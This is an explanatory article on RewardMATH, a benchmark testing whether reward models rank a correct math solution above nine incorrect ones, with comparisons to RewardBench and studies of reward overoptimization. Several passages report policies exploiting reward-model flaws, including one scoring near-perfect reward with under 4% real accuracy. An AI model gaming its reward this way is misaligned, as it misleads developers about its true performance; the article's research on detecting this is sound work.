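# RewardMATH: a benchmark for the robustness of reward models in mathematical reasoning

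## Reward models and the weakness of testing them on single pairs

RewardMATH is a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train or steer it. Seven researchers, mostly at Yonsei University in Seoul, released it in October 2024. It tests only whether a reward model scores a correct solution to a competition-style mathematics problem higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that a reward model's score on RewardMATH correlates strongly with the performance of a language model optimized against that reward model. They report almost no correlation for the mathematics part of RewardBench, the benchmark in wide use at the time.

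### What a reward model does

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model to recognize good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimizer uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model, which is called the policy.

The most common kind of reward model is a classifier. Developers take a trained language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs in which one answer is better than the other (the papers call the two "chosen" and "rejected"). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

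1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88%. Training widens the better answer's lead but does not specify which property of the answer should produce it. If the better answers in the training data also happen to be longer, a score that rises with length will fit the data too.

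A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one at OpenAI on human labels that marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They released the 800,000 labels, which cover 75,000 solutions, as the dataset PRM800K. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. This favors short solutions. A solution with two steps at 90% scores 81%, while one with eight steps at 95% scores 66%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) takes the geometric mean of the step scores instead, to reduce this effect.

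A generative judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two, so it needs no special output layer. It often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This approach takes more computation per answer, and the prompt often has to be adapted to the particular model.

In mathematics, a program can often do the same job by comparing the final answer with a known one. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) classes such rule-based rewards separately from learned ones. However, the check requires the answer in advance, and it passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues ran into the problem of bad reasoning when they trained reward models on final answers. Checkable answers are still an advantage for testing reward models. People disagree about which of two essays is better, so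 a reward model's low score on essays may reflect that disagreement rather than a weakness in the model. Kim and colleagues chose mathematics to remove this source of doubt.

### From scores to a better or worse policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models this way, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and their process reward model picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the test problems.

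In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. To keep training for higher scores from changing the policy too much, the algorithm applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Both methods raise the score, which is only a stand-in for quality. If a reward model slightly favors shorter solutions, some optimization against its scores might trim padding from the policy's solutions, but more might remove necessary steps. Overoptimization is the point at which raising the score starts to make true performance worse. Kim and colleagues credit Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton with documenting in 2023 that true reward rose at first, then fell as optimization continued.

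A good benchmark should predict overoptimization, because measuring it directly takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 runs of a reward model to measure it. To check whether a benchmark can replace such measurements, researchers plot one point per reward model, with its benchmark score on one axis and the performance of the resulting policy on the other. They fit a straight line and compute r², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. An r² of 1 means every point is on the line, and an r² of 0 means the line accounts for none of the variation. Because of the squaring, r² doesn't show whether the line slopes up or down, so a benchmark that ranked the worst reward models first could also have a high r².

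### The mathematics pairs in RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presented the first general toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its core dataset holds 2,985 prompts across chat, safety and reasoning, each with one better and one worse answer. A reward model scores the two answers separately and earns a point if it gives the better one a higher score, so random scoring gives 50%.

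The mathematics subset, PRM Math, has 447 such pairs and counts for half of the reasoning score. Code makes up the other half. The problems come from MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for testing from MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems. The correct solution in each pair is the human-written reference solution from MATH, and the incorrect one is a solution from PRM800K that a version of GPT-4 generated.

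Lightman and colleagues built that version from the base GPT-4 model, not the one in the public chatbot. The base model had learned only to predict the next piece of text and had no training on human preferences. They trained it further on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it to put each step of a solution on a new line so that people could label the steps one at a time. RewardBench therefore pairs a textbook-like solution written by a person with one from a model specially trained to spell out its steps.

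The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also questions the labels in PRM800K. It says about 20% of the annotations are incorrect, citing "recent findings" that it doesn't name, so the figure deserves caution. Nor does the figure mean that 20% of the pairs are bad, because PRM800K labels individual steps. If a solution ends in the wrong answer, a wrong label on one step leaves it just as incorrect. The labels would harm the benchmark if they caused a sound solution to be included as an incorrect one. Lambert and colleagues filtered for cases in which the model had made an error, and they describe their subsets as manually verified or taken from datasets with manual verification. The more serious objections to the subset apply even if every label is right.

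### A gap in length and style

People writing out solutions tend to skip steps they can do in their heads. Kim and colleagues found that the human solutions average 218.9 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes), against 407.1 for machine-generated ones. They do not say which machine solutions the second average covers, so the gap within the RewardBench pairs could differ somewhat, but the correct solution is usually the shorter one. A reward model can therefore score well on the subset by favoring short answers.

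Because reward models were known to favor long answers, RewardBench was designed so that the better answers were about as long as the worse ones or shorter. A model therefore can't gain points by preferring long answers, but in the mathematics subset it can still gain them by preferring short ones. Lambert and colleagues also acknowledged that the format of the reasoning data might contain spurious correlations, and they left open whether RewardBench scores would predict the results of training.

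Their own results suggest that something other than mathematics affects the scores. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, got 95.1% on the mathematics pairs, while GPT-4o, as a generative judge, got 72.5%. On the code pairs, where the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens, GPT-4o scored between 93.9% and 98.2% depending on the programming language, and the small model scored between 48.8% and 68.3%. Code and mathematics are different skills, but it is hard to believe that the small model was so much better than GPT-4o at judging mathematics. Kim and colleagues later concluded that the small model had a length bias, after its score fell sharply when they replaced the human solutions with machine-written ones.

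The two reward models at the bottom of the same table got equally odd scores of 4.3% and 8.7%. A model that scored at random would get roughly 45% to 55% on 447 pairs in 95 runs out of 100. To get 4.3%, a reward model has to detect a difference between the two solutions in almost every pair and score the wrong one higher. It could do this if the solutions on one side of nearly every pair had long, explicit steps.

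*AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematics models and reward models, makes the same point about style and suggests that it may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs has passed 95%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) have since released *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench as a whole, and report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

### The perfect-cube problem

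One pair from the subset, which Kim and colleagues print in full, shows how this works. The task is to find the smallest positive integer k for which 240k is a perfect cube. The two solutions are condensed below.

| Step | Correct solution (human) | Incorrect solution (GPT-4 without preference training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 = 2⁴ · 3 · 5 = 2³(2 · 3 · 5) | Plan: find the prime factors of 240 |
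| 2 | k is at least 2² · 3² · 5² = **900** | 240 → 2 · 120 → 2² · 60 → 2³ · 15 → 2³ · 3 · 5 |
| 3 | | So 240 = 2³ · 3 · 5 |
| 4 | | In a cube, every exponent is a multiple of 3 |
| 5 | | 2³ already fits; 3 and 5 have exponent 1 |
| 6 | | k has to raise the exponents of 3 and 5 |
| 7 | | The smallest way is to multiply by 3² and 5² |
| 8 | | k = 9 · 25 = **225** |

The human answer is correct, since 240 × 900 = 216,000 = 60³. The error in the other solution is in step 2, which rewrites 2² · 60 as 2³ · 15 instead of 2⁴ · 15 and so loses a factor of 2. The later steps are valid, but they use 120 (2³ · 3 · 5) instead of 240, and 225 is the smallest k that makes 120k a cube (30³ = 27,000).

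A reward model that could do the mathematics would detect the lost factor, even though the next six steps follow correctly from the mistake, and would rank the human solution first, even though it explains very little. A scorer that simply counts tokens and gives shorter texts higher scores would also rank the two-line human solution first, and the benchmark would record the same success for both.

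For the same problem, Kim and colleagues also print a correct solution by GPT-4o, which takes nine steps to reach 900, and an incorrect one by Google's Gemma-2-27B, which reaches 225 in five. The token counter would choose Gemma's because it is shorter. A policy trained on the token counter's scores would learn to write less, whether or not the mathematics was correct.

### One incorrect solution out of many

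Gemma gives the same answer as the incorrect solution in the RewardBench pair but makes a different mistake. It factors 240 correctly and notes that the exponent of 2 should rise from 4 to 6, but leaves the extra 2² out of k. A GPT-3.5 solution tries to divide where it should multiply and gets 120. WizardMath-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, sets up a faulty condition on the exponents and gets 3. An incorrect GPT-4o solution treats 2⁵ as if its exponent were a multiple of 3 and gets 450.

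For each problem, RewardBench tests a reward model on only one of these errors. This is the second fault Kim and colleagues found, and it would remain even if both solutions had the same length and style. A reward model may detect a dropped factor but miss a false rule about exponents. Averaging over 447 problems reduces the effect of luck, but every incorrect solution in the subset comes from the same GPT-4 variant, so the average covers only the kinds of error that model tends to make.

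Single pairs are also much easier than what reward models do in practice. Suppose a reward model scores 90% on single pairs, meaning that it ranks the correct solution above a random incorrect one 90% of the time. If it compared the correct solution with nine incorrect ones, and the comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct solution first only 0.9⁹ of the time, or about 39%. Real comparisons are not independent, because a correct solution that the model underrates will tend to lose to several incorrect ones. The true figure would therefore probably be higher than 39%, though it could still be well below 90%.

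Best-of-n sampling demands more of a reward model than a single-pair test does. If a policy solves a problem one time in four, then on average 48 of 64 samples are wrong, and a wrong solution is selected if the reward model scores even one of them above every correct sample. RewardMATH comes closer to these conditions by comparing one correct solution with nine incorrect ones.

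## How RewardMATH is built and how reward models score on it

RewardMATH uses 483 of the 500 problems in MATH500. The other 17 are probably missing because language models made too few mistakes on them to supply nine incorrect solutions. When Kim and colleagues built similar tests for code and safety in 2025, they removed every problem that lacked a full set of solutions.

### Where the ten solutions come from

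To close the gap in length and style between correct and incorrect solutions, RewardMATH used GPT-4 to rewrite the human solutions step by step. In 2025, Kim and colleagues described the same procedure with GPT-4o. They gave it the human solution and asked it to "regenerate your own solution" step by step. Their test set is probably the RewardMATH data, because eleven reward models have the same scores on both after rounding.

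Rewriting doesn't always make a solution longer. For the perfect-cube problem, GPT-4o's rewrite has two steps, the same as the human original. The three incorrect solutions printed beside it have four, five and eight steps, so a scorer that favors solutions with fewer tokens would still rank the correct one first. Across the whole set, though, Kim and colleagues found that the rewrites and the incorrect solutions had fairly similar lengths.

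Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, describe the nine incorrect solutions as randomly generated by 14 open and proprietary models, but the 2025 breakdown by Kim and colleagues lists 11 models. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the largest share, 12.6%, and GPT-4o wrote 5%. Because the solutions come from many models, a reward model can't score well just by recognizing one model's typical mistakes. But these models all date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger policy probably makes subtler mistakes.

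Labeling errors also affect more problems when each problem has nine incorrect solutions. *AceMath* warns that automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. If 1% of the "incorrect" solutions in RewardMATH were really correct, and the errors were independent, about 9% of the problems would have at least one mislabeled solution. A good reward model could then lose points for scoring a correct solution highly.

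### Accuracy and mean reciprocal rank

Accuracy is the share of problems for which the reward model scores the correct solution higher than all nine incorrect ones. Random scoring would give an accuracy of 10%.

Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit. It is 1 divided by the correct solution's rank, averaged over all problems. Random scoring would get about 29%, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10.

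Suppose a reward model scores ten solutions to the perfect-cube problem. The correct solution, which ends in 900, gets 1.4. Two incorrect solutions, which end in 225 and 450, get 2.1 and 1.7, and the other seven score below 1.4. The correct solution ranks third, so the problem adds zero to accuracy and 1/3 to the sum used to compute the mean reciprocal rank. The zero is fair for best-of-n sampling, because the user would receive the solution that ends in 225.

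The correct solution in this example still outscores seven of the nine incorrect ones, so the reward model would pass 78% of the time if it were tested against one incorrect solution chosen at random. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a study of generative judges with access to external tools, used RewardMATH this way, which raised the chance level to 50%. The study kept the rewritten correct solutions but dropped the benchmark's main feature, the comparison with nine incorrect solutions. The judges with tools beat the ordinary ones, but that doesn't establish how often they would pick the correct solution out of ten.

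Mean reciprocal rank is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving the correct solution from second place to first adds 1/2 to a problem's reciprocal rank, while moving it from tenth to fifth adds 1/10. *AceMath* and Du et al. report only accuracy, and all the RewardMATH scores below are accuracies.

### Tied scores

The correct solution must score strictly higher than all the others, so a tie for first counts as a failure. This hardly affects classifiers, whose scores have many decimal places, but generative judges often give whole-number grades, so solutions can easily tie.

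Suppose a judge gives full marks to every correct solution and to one in five incorrect ones. If those mistakes are independent, the correct solution is the only one with full marks on just 0.8⁹, or 13%, of the problems. A judge that gives every solution the same grade scores zero, which is worse than random scoring, even though it never ranks an incorrect solution above a correct one.

Giving no credit for ties makes practical sense because best-of-n sampling has no basis for choosing between tied answers, and a policy can't learn which of its answers are better if they all earn the same reward. But the penalty is greater than the harm ties do in practice. If the correct solution ties with one incorrect solution, choosing between them at random would select the correct one half the time.

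In RewardMATH, a tie between the only correct solution and an incorrect one is always a mistake. Malik and colleagues treat ties differently in one subset of RewardBench 2. Most of that benchmark has one correct answer among four, but this subset has several correct answers per prompt. These answers are equally valid, so their scores should be close. A reward model earns credit if the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

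### Combining the scores of steps

Multiplying a process reward model's step scores favors short solutions. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n steps, removes this advantage. For example, a solution that scores 0.95 at every step gets 0.95 overall, whatever its length.

However, the geometric mean can hide a bad step in a long solution. If seven steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, the product is 0.14 but the geometric mean is 0.78, so the solution would rank above one in which every step scores 0.75.

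Du and colleagues reproduce the 2024 RewardMATH scores of four process reward models under both methods. Three of the models scored a little over two points higher with the geometric mean, while Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B fell from 17.2% to 15.7%. None of the four scored above 21% with either method.

The choice between multiplication and the geometric mean mattered much more on RewardBench. *AceMath* lists Math-Shepherd at 94.4% there, next to the RewardMATH score of 17.2% that comes from multiplication. Kim and colleagues got 81.4% with the geometric mean on the same kind of pairs in 2025. Since the correct solution in those pairs is usually shorter, much of the 13-point difference probably comes from multiplication's penalty on long solutions.

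### The first results

According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most generative judges scored close to zero in 2024 because they gave all the solutions the same grade. The GPT-4 family was the main exception, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored somewhat above chance. The table below lists the 2024 RewardMATH scores alongside scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, all in percent.

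| Reward model | Type | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internlm2-7b-reward | classifier | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | classifier | 95.1 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | generative judge | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | classifier | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B (product) | process reward model | 94.4 | 17.2 |
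| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | generative judge | 70.7 | 15.3 |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0 | classifier | 60.4 | 7.2 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | classifier | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| *Random scoring* | | *50.0* | *10.0* |

Internlm2-7b-reward came first, ranking the correct solution highest for 180 of the 483 problems. ArmoRM, which had the highest RewardBench score in this table, did so for only 99. GPT-4o looked mediocre on RewardBench, but only the two Internlm2 models beat it on RewardMATH.

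The project page highlights Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, the small OpenAssistant model, because it did well on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0, the lowest-ranked classifier on RewardBench. They got 34 and 35 problems right, respectively, which is too small a difference to rank them. More importantly, neither did better than chance, since random scoring would get about 36 to 61 problems right in 95 runs out of 100. Beaver's low score is unsurprising because its training data came from a dataset about safety.

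### Later scores

In December 2024, two months after the release of RewardMATH, *AceMath* reported much higher scores. Its own 72-billion-parameter reward model reached 68.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B reached 68.5%, a difference of two problems. AceMath's 7-billion-parameter model got 57.8%. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, a process reward model, got 51.3%. Its RewardBench score was a modest 78.5%, perhaps because the human solutions there leave out the steps that such a model needs. Another small process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 59.4% on the 2025 test set, which may be the RewardMATH data.

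*AceMath* attributes its reward models' lead to training on varied, machine-written solutions. The training set has 356,000 problems with six solutions each, most of them from a pool of 14 language models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. RewardMATH takes its incorrect solutions from a similar mix. It is sensible to train a reward model on the kind of text it will have to score, but this gave the AceMath models an advantage over general reward models. Their lead may be smaller on solutions from unfamiliar policies.

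In the same paper's best-of-eight tests on seven mathematics datasets, the early leader, Internlm2-7b-reward, selected a correct solution 62.5% of the time on average. That was worse than taking the most common final answer among the eight solutions, which gave 65%. AceMath's 72-billion-parameter model reached 69.5%.

Du and colleagues tried to get a reward signal from ordinary language models without training a separate reward model. In their method, a language model reads the problem and a solution up to its final answer. The score is the average probability the model gives to the answer's tokens. They also tested other ways of using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

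| Way of scoring a solution | RewardMATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 2.1 |
| Classifier trained on the model's own solutions | 6.8 |
| Judge that gives whole-number grades | 13.3 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the solution is correct | 16.6 |
| Confidence in the final answer | 27.1 |
| Confidence, after one round of further training | 36.0 |
| Confidence, after two rounds | 38.7 |

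For the further training, the model wrote its own solutions to problems. Du and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, kept the pairs with the largest differences in confidence, and trained the model to prefer the correct solutions. The classifier in the table was trained on the first round of the same data and still scored below chance, so the method used to get a score from the model made a large difference.

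Du and colleagues attribute the judge's poor result partly to ties and partly to its tendency to give high grades. This is a reason to read the near-zero scores from 2024 cautiously, since whole-number grades can hide distinctions that the underlying model can make.

Perplexity ranked the correct solution first for only ten problems (2.1%), well below the roughly 10% expected if predictability were unrelated to correctness. Assuming that more predictable text got the higher score, the correct solutions must differ systematically in predictability from at least some of the incorrect ones. This is possibly because every correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite of a human text, while the incorrect ones are mostly other models' own solutions. Some difference in style therefore seems to have survived the rewriting, though here it counts against the correct solution.

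With larger Qwen2.5 models, confidence in the final answer scored 32.7% at 14 billion parameters, 40.2% at 32 billion and 38.5% at 72 billion. Du and colleagues conclude that their method beats most trained reward models. It does beat most of the 2024 models in their comparison, but they leave out Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and the AceMath models, which had scored between 57.8% and 68.9% ten months earlier.

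### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

Across eight Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, Du and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 (r² of about 0.69) between how well a model solves MATH problems and how well its confidence scores do on RewardMATH. They take this as evidence that stronger reasoners are better evaluators. But eight models from two families are a small sample, and larger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation alone doesn't show that skill at solving problems causes skill at evaluation.

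RewardMATH may not test whether a reward model can spot faulty reasoning. All the incorrect solutions printed for the perfect-cube problem end in a wrong answer. If this is true throughout the benchmark, a reward model that can solve a problem itself can pick the correct solution by its final answer. For the perfect-cube problem, it would only have to look for 900, without finding the dropped factor or the false rule about exponents. RewardMATH also wouldn't detect a reward model that gives high scores to bad reasoning with a right answer.

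*AceMath* reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 83.1% of MATH problems. If RewardMATH's 483 problems are about as hard as the rest, a system that used this shortcut, letting the model solve each problem and then choosing the solution with the matching answer, would score around 83%. That is more than twice the 38.5% the model scores by confidence, and well above the best trained reward model in *AceMath*. Today's language models would presumably do better.

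The gap also suggests that the reward models tested so far were not simply matching answers. A model's confidence in a final answer depends on the reasoning before it. Gemma's incorrect solution to the perfect-cube problem ends by calculating 3² · 5², which equals 225, so even a model that could solve the problem correctly might give 225 a high probability at that point.

It is harder to rule out that models remember the answers. MATH and its reference solutions have been public since 2021, and a language model that saw them in training might recall an answer without solving the problem. The AceMath team avoided training data derived from its other test sets but made an exception for MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. MATH has separate training and test problems, so the exception doesn't prove that test problems leaked into training. But the published scores can't be used to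 tell whether a model recalled an answer or evaluated the solution. A fairer test would apply the same one-to-many comparison to new problems and include incorrect reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

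## Evidence from policies optimized against reward models

A RewardMATH score would be useful if it predicted what happens to a policy optimized against the reward model, even if nobody knew why the reward model received that score. To test this, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* compares benchmark scores with changes in the policies' accuracy on mathematics test sets. The correlation was strong for RewardMATH. For RewardBench, the abstract reports "almost no correlation", while the project page reports "only a weak correlation" in one passage and "no correlation" in another.

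The researchers also mixed the two benchmarks, pairing correct solutions from one with incorrect solutions from the other. They concluded that making correct and incorrect solutions look alike helps, as does comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones.

A correlation at one level of optimization doesn't show whether further optimization would make the policy worse. The team therefore also tracked policies as optimization continued, which required measuring how far each policy had moved from its starting point.

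### Distance from the starting policy

The usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer the optimized policy generates has a probability under that policy and a probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is zero if the two policies are identical.

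For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives the distance. Suppose an answer scores higher than a share u of everything the policy might write for a problem. It wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Since any of the n samples could be the winner, selection makes the answer n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the natural logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives

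KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

assuming no ties. The distance is 0 for one sample, about 3.2 for 64 and about 5.9 for 1,024, so sixteen times as many samples add only 2.8.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and then falls as this distance grows. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score. The gain in true reward from best-of-n sampling closely followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model.

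This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a reward model's best result came at 64 samples, losing the whole gain would take nearly 900,000 samples. Best-of-n sampling is therefore a rather gentle test of a reward model. PPO can go much further because each training step starts from the policy the last step produced. In an extreme case from *Reward Under Attack*, a policy trained on a process reward model earned nearly perfect scores from it, while its accuracy on the mathematics was under 4%.

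Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. PPO reached and passed the peak at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did.

### Gold and oracle rewards

The RewardMATH paper measures true performance in two ways. The gold reward is the score of a stronger reward model that stands in for the truth, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The oracle reward records whether the final answer is right.

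The gold reward and the oracle reward each have a weakness. In their 2025 follow-up, Kim and colleagues took the gold reward from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, which performed best of their reward models in best-of-64 sampling. But in *AceMath*'s tests, this model passed only about half of the RewardMATH problems. A weaker reward model that shared its mistakes would look better than it was. The oracle reward avoids this problem but does not account for the reasoning.

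In the first of the 2024 experiments, the team trained reward models on different amounts of data and optimized policies against them with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Those trained on less data peaked at a lower KL divergence, so overoptimization began sooner. Gao and colleagues had also found that more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The experiment confirms that overoptimization occurs in mathematics and appears in the oracle reward too, but it doesn't test RewardMATH.

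The second experiment used existing reward models to select among solutions by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small policy specialized in mathematics. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that reward models with higher RewardMATH scores showed less collapse as the KL divergence grew, while RewardBench scores had no consistent relation to the collapse. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, the small model that did well only on RewardBench, overoptimized rapidly. This is the best evidence in the 2024 work that RewardMATH detects something RewardBench misses, though it comes from best-of-n sampling with a single policy.

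### How much of the correlation is built in

On RewardMATH, a reward model has to pick the one correct solution out of ten, which is almost exactly its task in best-of-10 sampling when one of the samples is correct. Malik and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks classes RewardMATH as a best-of-n test. Some correlation between RewardMATH scores and best-of-n results is therefore to be expected.

The resemblance between RewardMATH and best-of-n sampling can't fully explain the correlation, because a RewardBench pair is also a best-of-n test, with n = 2, and RewardBench scores predicted little. RewardMATH's solutions also come from many models, while best-of-n sampling draws them from one policy. The correlation shows that skill at picking out correct solutions carries over from one set of solutions to another, which is what matters when choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling. It is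 weaker evidence about PPO, because PPO changes the solutions the reward model has to score.

The problems overlap as well, since the 2025 follow-up also tests the policies on MATH500. A reward model that had memorized the answers would do well on both tests. Kim and colleagues partly address this with a second test set of 390 translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam.

The number of reward models is also small. The follow-up used 14, at least 11 of which had already appeared in the 2024 results. If 14 independent reward models gave a correlation of 0.7, or an r² of 0.49, the 95% confidence interval for r² would run from about 0.07 to 0.81. The models used are not independent, since some come from the same developer and probably share training data.

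### Reward models with deliberate errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question by training ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the preferences in the training data for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the other model by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

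Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO (r² of about 0.57 and 0.41). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. They expected best-of-n results to be easier to predict because the method is more stable and stays closer to the starting policy.

The difference was much larger for mathematics alone. The rank correlation between accuracy on mathematics pairs and results on mathematics prompts was 0.61 for best-of-n sampling but only 0.145 for PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts had a higher correlation with the PPO results in mathematics, at 0.313. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO, which trains a single policy on all of them.

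The 0.61 figure seems to conflict with the "almost no correlation" that the RewardMATH team found for RewardBench. But the gold reward models here shared an origin and most of their training data with the models under test. If both sets of models favored short solutions, that preference would count as correct in this experiment. The RewardMATH team compared reward models from many developers and checked the final answers, so favoring short solutions would not have counted as success on its own.

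Wen and colleagues also tested whether more answers per prompt would help. Going from two to five raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When they held the cost of human labeling constant, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO. That cost matters less in mathematics, where a program can check most answers, but the small gains suggest that RewardMATH's nine incorrect solutions may not improve its predictions much by themselves.

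More fundamentally, accuracy doesn't show what kind of errors a reward model makes. Suppose its score is the true reward plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting higher-scoring answers then partly selects for noise, but the true reward still rises by half a point on average for every point of score. Noise of this kind makes optimization less efficient but doesn't make the policy worse. The true reward falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, for example if the reward model gives its highest scores to solutions that leave out necessary steps.

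Wen and colleagues observed both patterns in reward models with similar accuracy. In some cases gold reward hardly dropped, and in others it declined noticeably. RewardMATH should detect more of the harmful errors than a single pair does, because the correct solution has to beat all nine incorrect ones. But a search through 1,024 samples, or a long PPO run, can find mistakes that are missing from any fixed set of nine.

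Some evidence suggests that mathematics is a good subject for such tests. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compared benchmark rankings with people's ratings of policies after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Of the five domains with checkable answers, mathematics best predicted those ratings. Because the training method and measure of success were different, this finding doesn't offset the weak PPO result in mathematics.

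### Very different scores, similar PPO results

RewardBench 2, which usually has one correct answer among four, provides a larger test of one-to-many comparison. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early checkpoint of an open language model. The selected answers' average score on seven test sets, including MATH, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores (r² of about 0.76). About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so problems shared with the downstream tests can't explain this correlation.

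This policy was chosen partly because it was weak. Stronger policies got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. For the same reason, RewardMATH scores would probably correlate less with the results of a current policy, which solves most MATH problems on the first try.

Malik and colleagues then ran PPO from the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The table gives scores in percent, and the best-of-16 and PPO scores are averages over several tasks. "Matched" means that the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and that its training data covered the prompts PPO used.

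| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same line, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy started at 54.1. All nine strong, matched reward models raised it by about the same amount, although their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. The policy reached 60.2 with the lowest-scoring reward model and 59.8 with the highest-scoring one.

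A straight line fitted to these nine gives an r² of about 0.07 for PPO, with a slight downward slope. Adding the three weak models, which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences, raises r² to about 0.78. The benchmark is good at identifying reward models that are bad enough to harm the policy, but it can't rank the decent ones. A high r² for any benchmark, including RewardMATH, could hide the same pattern if the sample contains a few very poor reward models. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b and Beaver-7b-v2.0, which both scored below chance on RewardMATH, may be such models.

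These results don't contradict the claim that RewardMATH predicts overoptimization. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's PPO runs, so a reward model whose policy peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one whose policy stayed at the same peak. Their tasks also go well beyond mathematics.

### Reward models that do not match the policy

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the poor PPO results. The two reward models that matched the policy's lineage but had different training prompts also underperformed, though by less.

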